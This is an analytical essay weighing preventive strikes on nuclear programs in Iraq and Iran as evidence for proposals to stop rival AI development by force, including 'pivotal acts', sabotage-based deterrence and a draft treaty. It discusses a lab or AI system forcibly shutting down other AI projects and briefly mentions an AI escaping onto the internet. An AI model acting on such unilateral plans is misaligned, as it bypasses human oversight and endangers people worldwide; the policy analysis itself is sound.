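# What preventive attacks on rival weapons programs suggest about stopping rival AI development by force

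## What is a pivotal act, and why compare it with attacks on weapons programs?

In writing about the dangers of advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action that decisively lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. People who use the term usually picture one actor with very powerful AI preventing everyone else from building a dangerous system. Nobody has done this, but states have tried for decades to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges with a computer worm, Stuxnet, around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks are the closest thing we have to evidence about what happens when someone uses force against a technology that a rival is still developing.

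### The term and its history

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on AI risk, coined the term "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long time span excludes actions that are merely useful. The entry calls the definition "guarded", meaning that users should resist stretching it, because people have a motive to present their existing work as pivotal. Someone who studies unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even if each step is true, the work would be only one small influence among a great many.

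The same entry illustrates the threshold with a card game. The deck holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences (AI far beyond human ability), and cards are dealt until someone draws a red ace, meaning a good outcome, or a black ace, meaning a disaster. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer does not qualify either. The original idea did not require force, or even an opponent. Arbital's candidates include making some humans far more intelligent than anyone now alive, and running simulated human researchers at enormous speed so that they have time to work out how to make AI safe. They also include preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage.

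"Pivotal" at first described events of this size whether good or bad. By late 2021 researchers used it only for the good ones, because they had no clear word for a winning move, and called the bad ones existential catastrophes. In the meantime, MIRI had written in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* about systems with the minimum capabilities needed to end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which some developer might destroy the world. MIRI added that it was not trying to build such a system itself. Arbital had had an entry on pivotal acts since 2015, but the term spread widely only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. In June 2022 the forum writer Raemon complained, in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, that most people had learned the term from context and now applied it to anything that would delay AGI (AI that matches people across most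 mental tasks) by a few years or decades.

The looser sense is now the more common one. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer from the volunteer project AISafety.info, reports that the term typically refers to a unilateral action that uses powerful AI to greatly delay AI progress or limit who can build dangerous systems. Some people would now count even a human attack on a single laboratory, which Yudkowsky's version excludes because the attack involves no powerful AI. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) described the common version more bluntly, as an institution using AGI to "forcibly shut down all other AGI projects". Critch's "forcibly" includes hacking, physical sabotage, mass propaganda and threats.

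Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is "burn all GPUs", which means disabling all the world's graphics processing units, the chips used to train most large AI models. He does not advocate it. Tiny machines would have to hunt for chips all over the open world, and he thinks an AI that could direct them would be needlessly hard to make safe. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop the next developer from destroying the world six months or three years later. In a reply to Critch's follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky explained that he had also said it "to be frank about these things being scary".

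Taken literally, the example would not qualify as a pivotal act, because people could replace the melted chips unless something stopped them. A defender of pivotal acts conceded this in the discussion under Critch's first essay, and *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, makes the same point. A reply to Raemon's post argued that a six-year delay would be pivotal if somebody also had a plan that needed six years and ended in lasting safety. Without such a plan, the world would face the same danger six years later. Air forces that bomb reactors also have this problem, on a smaller scale.

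### Three proposals that people confuse

Proposals for stopping rival AI by force differ in who acts, against whom, and with whose consent. In the most ambitious, loosely called a pivotal act, a single laboratory or an AI system it controls stops every other AI project on Earth. The laboratory is a company with no army and no mandate, and its targets include the projects of nuclear-armed governments. Critch objects partly to who would be acting. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in emergencies, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but that AI developers are the wrong people to plan this.

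A state could instead attack one rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence based on that possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage in this system protects a balance among several powers. A pivotal act would end that balance, so by this reasoning foreign governments would want to disable a laboratory that was preparing one.

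Finally, states could agree to halt the most dangerous work and enforce the agreement together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI, contains a draft of such a treaty, led by the United States and China. Article 12 allows "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publish its purpose and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and a council reviews the action afterwards. The treaty is meant to settle in advance who will accept an attack as legitimate, which past attackers mostly left until afterwards.

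*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise distinguishes a world restrained by threats of sabotage from one under a verified agreement, and asks what might move states from threats to agreement. Advocates tend to choose precedents that blur this distinction. As precedents for their twelfth article, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the disarmament of Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq is the only one of these cases in which an international body sent inspectors to oversee the destruction of a country's weapons, and even there the United States and Britain bombed in 1998 without a new Security Council vote. One or two governments, acting on their own judgment, carried out Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes, so these cases are much stronger evidence about states that attack rivals than about the enforcement of a treaty.

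### Prevention, bomb material and inspections

A state acts pre-emptively when it strikes an enemy whose attack has begun or is about to. It acts preventively when it strikes because it expects to be in more danger later, although no attack is coming yet. Preventive action is more of a choice, and governments and lawyers accept it far less readily. Bombing an unfinished reactor is preventive, and so are all three AI proposals, including the draft treaty, although its text speaks of "pre-emptive actions" in self-defence. Its drafters would answer that superintelligence might arrive so fast, and do so much harm, that the last chance for self-defence comes while developers are still building it. That is still an argument for acting before an attack is imminent, so it has to be defended as a case for prevention.

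States usually launch preventive attacks because they fear a coming shift in power. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to behave well, but little will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and powerful AI. A rival might doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Any one of these doubts, the first two about capability and the third about intention, could be enough to prevent a war. Analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely.

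In the nuclear case, rivals mainly watch a state's ability to make bomb material, which it can do in two ways. The first is enrichment, which uses centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from less than 1% in natural uranium. Most power reactors need up to about 5% and weapons typically use about 90%, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. The second is to run a reactor, which turns some of the ordinary uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. Reactors are large and hard to hide, while a centrifuge hall can fit underground. Analysts use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to make enough material for one weapon once it decided to. Building the weapon itself takes longer.

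Civil and military nuclear work share much of the same material and equipment (US Department of Energy, 2021), so other states want someone to check how they are used. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through safeguards, which it describes as technical measures to verify that nobody misuses nuclear facilities or diverts material from peaceful uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept them. Inspectors keep accounts of material and check that a state's declarations are correct and complete. According to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, the formal aim is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors can raise an alarm but cannot stop a government that is willing to be caught. Their presence also reassures neighbouring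 states, and the IAEA notes that distrust between states can itself be a reason to want the bomb. An attack that ends inspections therefore removes this reassurance as well as depriving the attacker of information.

### Four tests for an attack

An attack acts directly on a program's technical ability. It acts on the government's resolve, its determination to finish the weapon, only through what leaders conclude from it, and they may conclude that they need the weapon more than they had thought. The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a program has *W* years of work left at its current pace, and bombs destroy work worth another *d* years. If the government then works *k* times as fast as before, it will finish after (*W* + *d*)/*k* years instead of *W*. The delay is

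(*W* + *d*)/*k* − *W*,

which is above zero only while *k* is smaller than 1 + *d*/*W*. With eight years left and two years of work destroyed, a pace only 25% faster wipes out the whole gain. With one year left and the same damage, the government would have to triple its pace. Real programs do not advance so evenly, and some cannot speed up at all for want of engineers or parts. Still, the arithmetic explains how an early strike can do heavy damage and buy nothing. It also exposes an awkward case. If a government was never going to finish the weapon, an attack has no bomb to delay and can only give it a reason to start.

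The first thing to establish in each case is the delay, meaning the extra time compared with what would have happened without the attack. The number of machines destroyed is a poor measure of this. Resolve has to be judged separately, from leaders' orders, budgets, staff numbers, and what officials said in private before and after the attack. Public defiance is weak evidence of resolve, since a government that has just been bombed will sound defiant whatever it intends.

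Another test is whether the work became harder to see. After an attack, a government may expel inspectors, bury its plants or split them among many small sites. This makes the next target harder to find. It also makes the delay harder to measure, because from outside a hidden program can look much like a stopped one.

The remaining test is which allies, neutral states and international bodies accepted the attack as justified. Their acceptance is distinct from legality, though the two influence each other. It matters because bombing alone seldom ends a weapons program. Sanctions, export controls and renewed inspections all need the cooperation of governments that did not take part in the attack, and these governments can refuse.

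Advocates already cite this history. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, and recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The comparison is valid but limited. In both fields, a government watches a rival work, partly in secret, on a technology that has civil uses but might upset the balance of power, and has to decide whether to act before it is sure.

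The record of these attacks can still mislead. There are few cases, and several involve the same two countries, Iraq and Iran, so they are not independent trials. Attackers have mostly chosen targets too weak to hit back hard, so we can infer little from these cases about a clash between the United States and China. Every estimate of delay also depends on a guess about what would have happened without the attack, and historians with access to captured files and retired scientists still disagree about those guesses. The comparison is closest for a state that attacks one rival and loosest for a laboratory that tries to stop everyone, since no attacker has ever attempted that. If bombing could not hold back one middling country for long, holding back the whole world looks harder still. A believer in pivotal acts can reply that no air force ever had a superintelligence to plan with, and the nuclear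 record gives us no way to rule that reply out.

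## Did bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981 delay an Iraqi bomb or speed it up?

Advocates of preventive strikes cite Israel's raid on Iraq as their main success. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor outside Baghdad, and when the United States went to war with Iraq ten years later, Saddam Hussein still had no bomb. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as many as 15 years. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter checked such claims against the accounts of former Iraqi nuclear scientists and concluded that the raid did not substantially delay the program and may even have sped it up.

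### The reactor and the two raids

In 1974 Iraq, already a member of the NPT, began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and instead sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water, along with a much smaller reactor. The two became known as Osirak. Saddam, then vice-president, said publicly in September 1975 that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq nevertheless accepted IAEA inspections and a French staff at the site until 1989, and France promised to withhold fuel if Iraq misused the reactor.

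In September 1980, in the opening days of the Iran-Iraq war and before Israel's raid, Iranian jets struck Tuwaitha, the research complex where the reactor stood. They missed the reactor. According to Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, the CIA reported damage only to secondary buildings. Even so, the raid gave Iraq an excuse to keep IAEA inspectors out for a few months, on the grounds that the plant was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

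Israel had tried diplomacy, sabotage and assassination without stopping the project. Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to strike before the reactor started up, so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material. His cabinet debated the plan in October 1980. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence both questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and warned of the political consequences, but Begin prevailed. In June 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the larger reactor at Tuwaitha in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

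Within days of the raid, Begin defended it against foreign critics, including President Ronald Reagan. Begin said that Israel had prevented another Holocaust and would let no enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) traces this policy, now called the Begin doctrine, to the decision to bomb the reactor. The UN Security Council condemned the raid later that month.

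The raid did less physical damage than its reputation suggests. CIA analysts reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the bombs had wrecked the reactor's containment and control room but done little or no harm to many underground components. They thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay, but France never rebuilt it. So any delay the raid caused on the plutonium route came mostly from France's later decision not to rebuild, which Israel could not have counted on.

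### The case that the strike backfired

Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, because reactors of its type have few neutrons to spare. Estimates of how much it could make differed widely. Reiter collected several, all of which assume that Iraq escaped detection. The most compact bomb designs need about 5 kg of plutonium, and Iraq might have needed more. The last column of the table gives the time to accumulate 5 kg at each estimated rate, except in the bottom row, where it gives the research service's own range.

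| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to a first bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | none given | 10 to 30 years |

The CIA thought Iraq might make as much as 10 kg of plutonium a year by surrounding the core with extra uranium, but its analysts strongly believed that the French or the IAEA would notice. Reiter thinks they would have noticed any serious attempt. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. French technicians worked at the site every day, and the IAEA expected to visit every two to four weeks. The reactor would also have used far more fuel than research needed, and France supplied the fuel. France was trying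 to switch Iraq to a new fuel, Caramel, with about 7% uranium-235 instead of 93%, which would have made plutonium production even harder. France might have given way on this without the raid, but François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president a few weeks before the attack.

The inspectors are the weaker part of this argument. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that Iraq could have evaded them, and Iraq's later conduct gives him some support. The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004), based on the American-led search of the country after the 2003 invasion, describes secret enrichment research that began under Iraq's atomic energy commission, based at Tuwaitha. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s without discovering it. But their job was to account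 for declared material, and a reactor pool with French technicians present is much easier to watch than a whole research complex. Reiter's case also rests on the fuel supply, since France could have withheld fuel even if Iraq had fooled the inspectors for a while.

Reiter also argues that the attack strengthened Saddam's resolve to get a bomb. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned. He told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with" and that it would now build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded him to remain in the NPT, so that inspectors could keep confirming that the reactor was in ruins while work on the bomb went on elsewhere. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

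Iraq's reaction was more gradual than those totals suggest. The Iraq Survey Group dates the first enrichment office to January 1982, seven months after the raid, with a staff of no more than several hundred. Iraq did not begin to take what the investigators considered serious steps until near the end of its war with Iran. It formed a weapons group in 1987 and that year started building a large plant for electromagnetic separation, an old method that sorts isotopes with powerful magnets. German engineers brought centrifuge designs in 1988. The program employed several thousand people when it ended in early 1991. The raid may explain why Iraq started, but the large expansion came about six years later, during the war with Iran.

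Western governments saw very little of this. The CIA's 1983 assessment found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", a year and a half after the enrichment office opened. CIA analysts had noticed that Iraq was becoming more secretive and had some interest in laser enrichment, but they still looked mainly for reactors and plutonium. They expected no bomb material before the 1990s unless Iraq got much more foreign help, and thought that even then Iraq would need a foreign reactor. Their date was roughly right, but Iraq was pursuing a bomb through enrichment instead of a reactor.

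### What Iraq would have done without the raid

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed Jafar and other scientists, reached a more qualified conclusion than Reiter. Her paper *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability. Carpenter and Grufman's review of new research, *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (2011), quotes her judgment that the most important consequence was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts. She also cautioned against predicting the results of other attacks from this one.

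Her Iraqi sources describe Osirak as a training reactor, not the source of bomb plutonium that Israel feared. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief published that October, she writes that Iraq meant the reactor to teach its scientists skills they would need if they later obtained a better reactor free of inspections. On this account, Israel destroyed a training facility, and the scientists then went to work on enrichment.

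Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence Reiter considers the best argued, held that the raid prevented one by closing the plutonium route. He argued that this forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, where it could not solve the supply and engineering problems in time, and that without the raid Iraq might have spent the same money on secret reactors. Iraq did not reopen the plutonium route. It began planning a secret reactor in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, but never got beyond theoretical studies and dropped the project around 1988.

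Reiter objects that Tamsett's figure for Osirak's plutonium output, 25 kg a year, is three times the Israeli estimate. He also points out that Iraq had not mastered weapon design by 1991, a problem it would have faced whether it used plutonium or uranium. The absence of a bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the raid delayed one, because Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by then even without the raid.

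Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on how fast Osirak would have made plutonium and whether Iraq would have been caught cheating. Jafar expected that, without the Gulf War, the centrifuge plant would have produced enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Suppose that Osirak had instead started up in 1982 and that nobody had caught Iraq cheating. At the Israeli rate, Iraq would have had enough plutonium for its first bomb within the year, so the raid delayed the material by about 11 years. At the CIA's rate, the delay was about six years. By the congressional estimate, the plutonium would have arrived between 1992 and 2012, so the raid delayed the material by at most a couple of years and may have brought it forward by nearly two decades. If France had caught Iraq and cut off the fuel, the reactor would have produced no bomb, and the date would have depended on when Saddam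 chose to start enriching uranium in secret.

To settle this, it would help most to know whether Saddam had ordered an enrichment plan, a budget for a second reactor, or a weapons design team before the June 1981 raid. There is some evidence that he intended to build a bomb. Ramberg cites captured records in which Saddam told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. In March 1981, Iraq bought uranium from Niger without telling the IAEA. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but he takes this from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom Saddam's own son-in-law called a "professional liar".

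However, Saddam jailed his best physicist, which a ruler in a hurry for a bomb does not usually do. Braut-Hegghammer called the effort before the raid "both directionless and disorganized". In *Osirak Revisited*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) went through Reiter's footnotes and reports that the Iraqi scientists all dated the secret enrichment effort to the days just after the attack and all denied that Osirak belonged to a weapons program. Men who worked for Saddam have a reason to describe their earlier work as innocent. Still, they admitted to the later program, and no one has produced documents showing an earlier one.

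Most likely, Saddam wanted a bomb in 1981 but had no working program to build one, and the raid led him to start one. That makes it hard to calculate a delay, because there was no expected completion date to push back. But the claim that the raid sped up an Iraqi bomb also rests on a guess. Iraq was fighting a long war against Iran, its larger neighbour, and Saddam might have ordered secret enrichment within a few years even if Israel had never attacked. Lewis compares a plutonium reactor under inspection with a hidden enrichment program, and would rather face the reactor. That preference holds up even if both would have produced a bomb at the same time, because France could have shut off the reactor, while nobody outside Iraq could see the enrichment program.

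Some defenders claim much more than a delay. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, wrote in 2025 that the mission "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions" (quoted critically by the Libertarian Institute). But Iraq still had thousands of people working on enrichment in 1990. A more modest defence is that delay allows time for a lucky event to stop a program. In August 1990 Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the war that followed ended his program a few years short of success. If the raid did delay the program, the delay proved useful because Saddam made that mistake.

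### What the bombers missed in 1991

After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to make a single weapon from fuel for its research reactors. Some of that fuel was about 12 kg of weapons-grade uranium that France had delivered in 1980. In 1983 the CIA had concluded that the Israeli raid prevented Iraq from diverting the French fuel until it rebuilt the reactor. But Iraq still had the fuel and no longer cared about keeping it for a reactor. It planned to take the fuel despite IAEA safeguards, but ran out of time before finishing the centrifuges, uranium processing or weapon design.

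The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991 also bombed the nuclear program, with far more aircraft than Israel had used. The Iraq Survey Group reported that the bombing hit nearly all the key sites that processed nuclear material or did weapons research, devastated many facilities at Tuwaitha and largely destroyed both electromagnetic plants. It missed the centrifuge program because coalition planners had not found the research centre at Rashdiya or the planned production site at Furat. A Pentagon spokesman said Furat was not bombed because it looked like a general industrial plant, according to Reuters' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, confirmed that the intelligence agencies had not identified all of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities.

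The inspectors who arrived in May 1991 knew little more than the pilots had. The IAEA had read press speculation about secret work but had no hard information, and it now relied on what governments chose to tell it. Iraq had declared only the nuclear material it had already reported, along with some buildings at Tuwaitha and one uranium plant. It had left out both electromagnetic plants, the centrifuge sites and the weapons laboratories.

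The Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports, describes how the concealment failed. Iraqi crews buried equipment from the electromagnetic program, dug it up again and trucked it from site to site. When inspectors were refused entry to a military camp, they photographed the trucks leaving by the back, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September the inspectors seized a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force and returned them about six hours later without the papers on weapon design, but the inspectors had kept enough to prove that Al Atheer, supposedly a materials plant, was for developing and making nuclear weapons. That month, the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed parts of the program that outsiders had not known about before the war.

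The IAEA had completed most of the destruction by November 1992. It blew up more than 50,000 square metres of floor space and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 items of equipment. By February 1994 it had shipped all known weapons-usable material out of Iraq, including the reactor fuel that had survived two bombing campaigns. Ramberg concludes that air power only slowed Iraq and that inspectors removed the danger.

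An air force can destroy only what its planners have already identified. Inspectors can use documents to find buildings, trace suppliers from what they find there, and return to check for rebuilding. But ordinary safeguards inspections had failed in Iraq throughout the 1980s. The inspectors of 1991 succeeded because Iraq had lost a war, the Security Council had given them sweeping rights, and sanctions punished refusal. Bombing had also wrecked many of the buildings they came to dismantle. Even so, they did not get a full account of the centrifuge work until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the program's former head, fled the country and Iraq hurriedly handed over papers it had hidden.

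### The invasion of 2003

By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq retained any practical ability to make weapons material, but it cautioned that this did not prove Iraq had none. Iraq had destroyed some equipment and records without witnesses, and its explanations were inconsistent. Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors that year and did not let them return until November 2002.

By then the American and British governments were arguing that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. US intelligence agencies had concluded that these included the nuclear program, though the State Department's analysts dissented. The returning inspectors found no evidence of this before they had to leave in March 2003. The invasion began days later, and few governments accepted the legal case for it.

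Iraq's nuclear weapons program had ended in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group found no concerted effort to restart it and concluded that Iraq's ability to do so had declined every year. It also found no attempt to buy uranium abroad after 1991. In a letter from May 2001 that investigators recovered, Iraq's embassy in Nairobi reported turning down a Ugandan businessman who had offered some. To restart the program, Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuges, build thousands of them and produce tons of uranium gas to feed them.

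The mistake was understandable. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey, wrote in a passage reproduced by Britain's Iraq Inquiry that Saddam aimed to end sanctions while preserving the capability to rebuild his weapons. Saddam had forbidden his former weapons scientists to leave the country and raised their pay. In 2002 Iraq was buying equipment for making magnets and carbon fibre that could also have served a centrifuge program, although the investigators found no such purpose. Analysts who saw these purchases remembered how much they had missed in 1983 and 1991 and had good reason to fear missing a weapons program again, and Iraq's long record of lying made its true statements hard to believe.

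Saddam still wanted a bomb, as the invaders believed, but he was not building one. The war killed well over 100,000 people. The United States also barred the IAEA's monitors from returning, so the outside world could no longer inspect what remained of the old nuclear program. The broadcaster RFE/RL later reported that, based on satellite photographs, the IAEA had found that entire buildings from the pre-1991 program had disappeared, along with the high-precision equipment inside them.

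## What have the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 achieved so far?

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program for 12 days in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 they began a much wider war, which was still unresolved in late November. The attacks wrecked the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were running, and American intelligence agencies think this added about half a year to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. But Iran still appears to have the uranium it would use, and nobody outside the country can say where all of it is. Inspectors who arrived in Iraq after the bombing there found what the pilots had missed, but Iran, where inspectors were already at work when the bombing began, has not let them back into the bombed sites since.

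### Iran's program on the eve of the attacks

Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% uranium-235 and accepted strict inspections in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and imposed heavy sanctions. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) recounts that Iran then accelerated its program, despite years of sabotage, including Stuxnet.

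By 13 June 2025 Iran had nearly ten tonnes of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Most of it was enriched to 5% uranium-235 or less, but 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. Going from 60% to the 90% typical of weapons is a short step. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Centrifuges have to remove all but about five of the other 993 to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%. The IAEA estimates that Iran's stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

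Before the bombing, inspectors still had access to the declared plants and the uranium in them, but to little else. In February 2021 Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and had closed its centrifuge workshops to them. The IAEA therefore does not know how many centrifuges Iran has made since. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had for years failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

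In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American agencies still believed Iran was not building a bomb and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. They dated the end of Iran's warhead program to 2003. But by March 2024 American and Israeli sources had reportedly learned of new computer modelling and of experiments with explosives and neutrons, any of which might shorten Iran's path to a crude bomb. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that American analysts waited for more conclusive signs while the Israelis favoured early warning. The American position was not entirely settled, since Gabbard's office had at some point dropped its usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work on a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 17 June 2025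 that his agency had no proof of "a systemic effort" to build one.

Iran's ability to build a bomb was less in doubt. Before the attack, US agencies thought Iran could make enough bomb-grade uranium and turn it into a weapon in three to six months, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. If the agencies were right on both points, Iran, like Iraq in 1981, had not decided to build a bomb, so an attack had none to delay. The attackers could answer that Khamenei might change his mind at any time, and that if Iran needed longer to build a bomb, everyone else would have more time to notice.

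### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping its largest conventional bomb on the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow and also striking Natanz and Isfahan. All three sites belonged to Iran's declared program and were under safeguards (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*).

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group run by the former inspector David Albright, concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all the centrifuges installed at Iran's three working enrichment plants. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) gives the total as nearly 22,000. The strikes also badly damaged Iran's ability to make new centrifuges and the uranium gas that they spin, and destroyed the workshops at Isfahan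 that handled uranium metal. Israel killed several leading nuclear scientists. The IAEA judged that the attacks had affected eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, seven that held nuclear material and one unfinished reactor. It listed 13 others as unaffected and could not assess the new plant at Isfahan.

Nobody has shown that the attacks destroyed Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium enriched to 60% was in tunnels at Isfahan. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names two other important sites that the June campaign did not attack: Pickaxe Mountain, a complex near Natanz, and Taleghan 2, a building at the Parchin military site that Iran had used for work on explosives. The number of centrifuges Iran had in storage was also unknown, because inspectors had not seen the workshops for more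 than four years.

### The war of 2026

Iran and the United States held three rounds of talks in February, before the second war. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation suggested publicly that Iran might dilute its 60% uranium and let inspectors into the bombed sites if the United States lifted all sanctions. After the last round, Oman, the mediator, announced that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium. But Trump still wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely, and Iran's foreign minister refused. According to Oman, the two governments had agreed to send technical teams to Vienna the following Monday, but the attack came on the Saturday. We cannot know whether the talks would have succeeded, but if they had, they would have dealt with the uranium, which the bombing has not done.

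Trump said Iran had been trying to rebuild its nuclear program. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, written as the war began, reports no significant effort to restore the main sites. The war was also meant to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, weaken the armed groups it supports, and bring down its government. The two sides agreed to a truce on 7 April, but by 20 July American aircraft and missiles had struck Iran on nine nights in a row. In mid-November, talks were deadlocked.

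News reports and the IAEA seem to contradict each other about whether the 2026 attacks damaged nuclear sites. Reuters reported on 19 November that the United States and Israel had made no major strikes on Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025 (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, The Jerusalem Post). But three weeks earlier, IAEA head Grossi had told the UN Security Council about facilities "damaged in the military attacks of 2025 and 2026", according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

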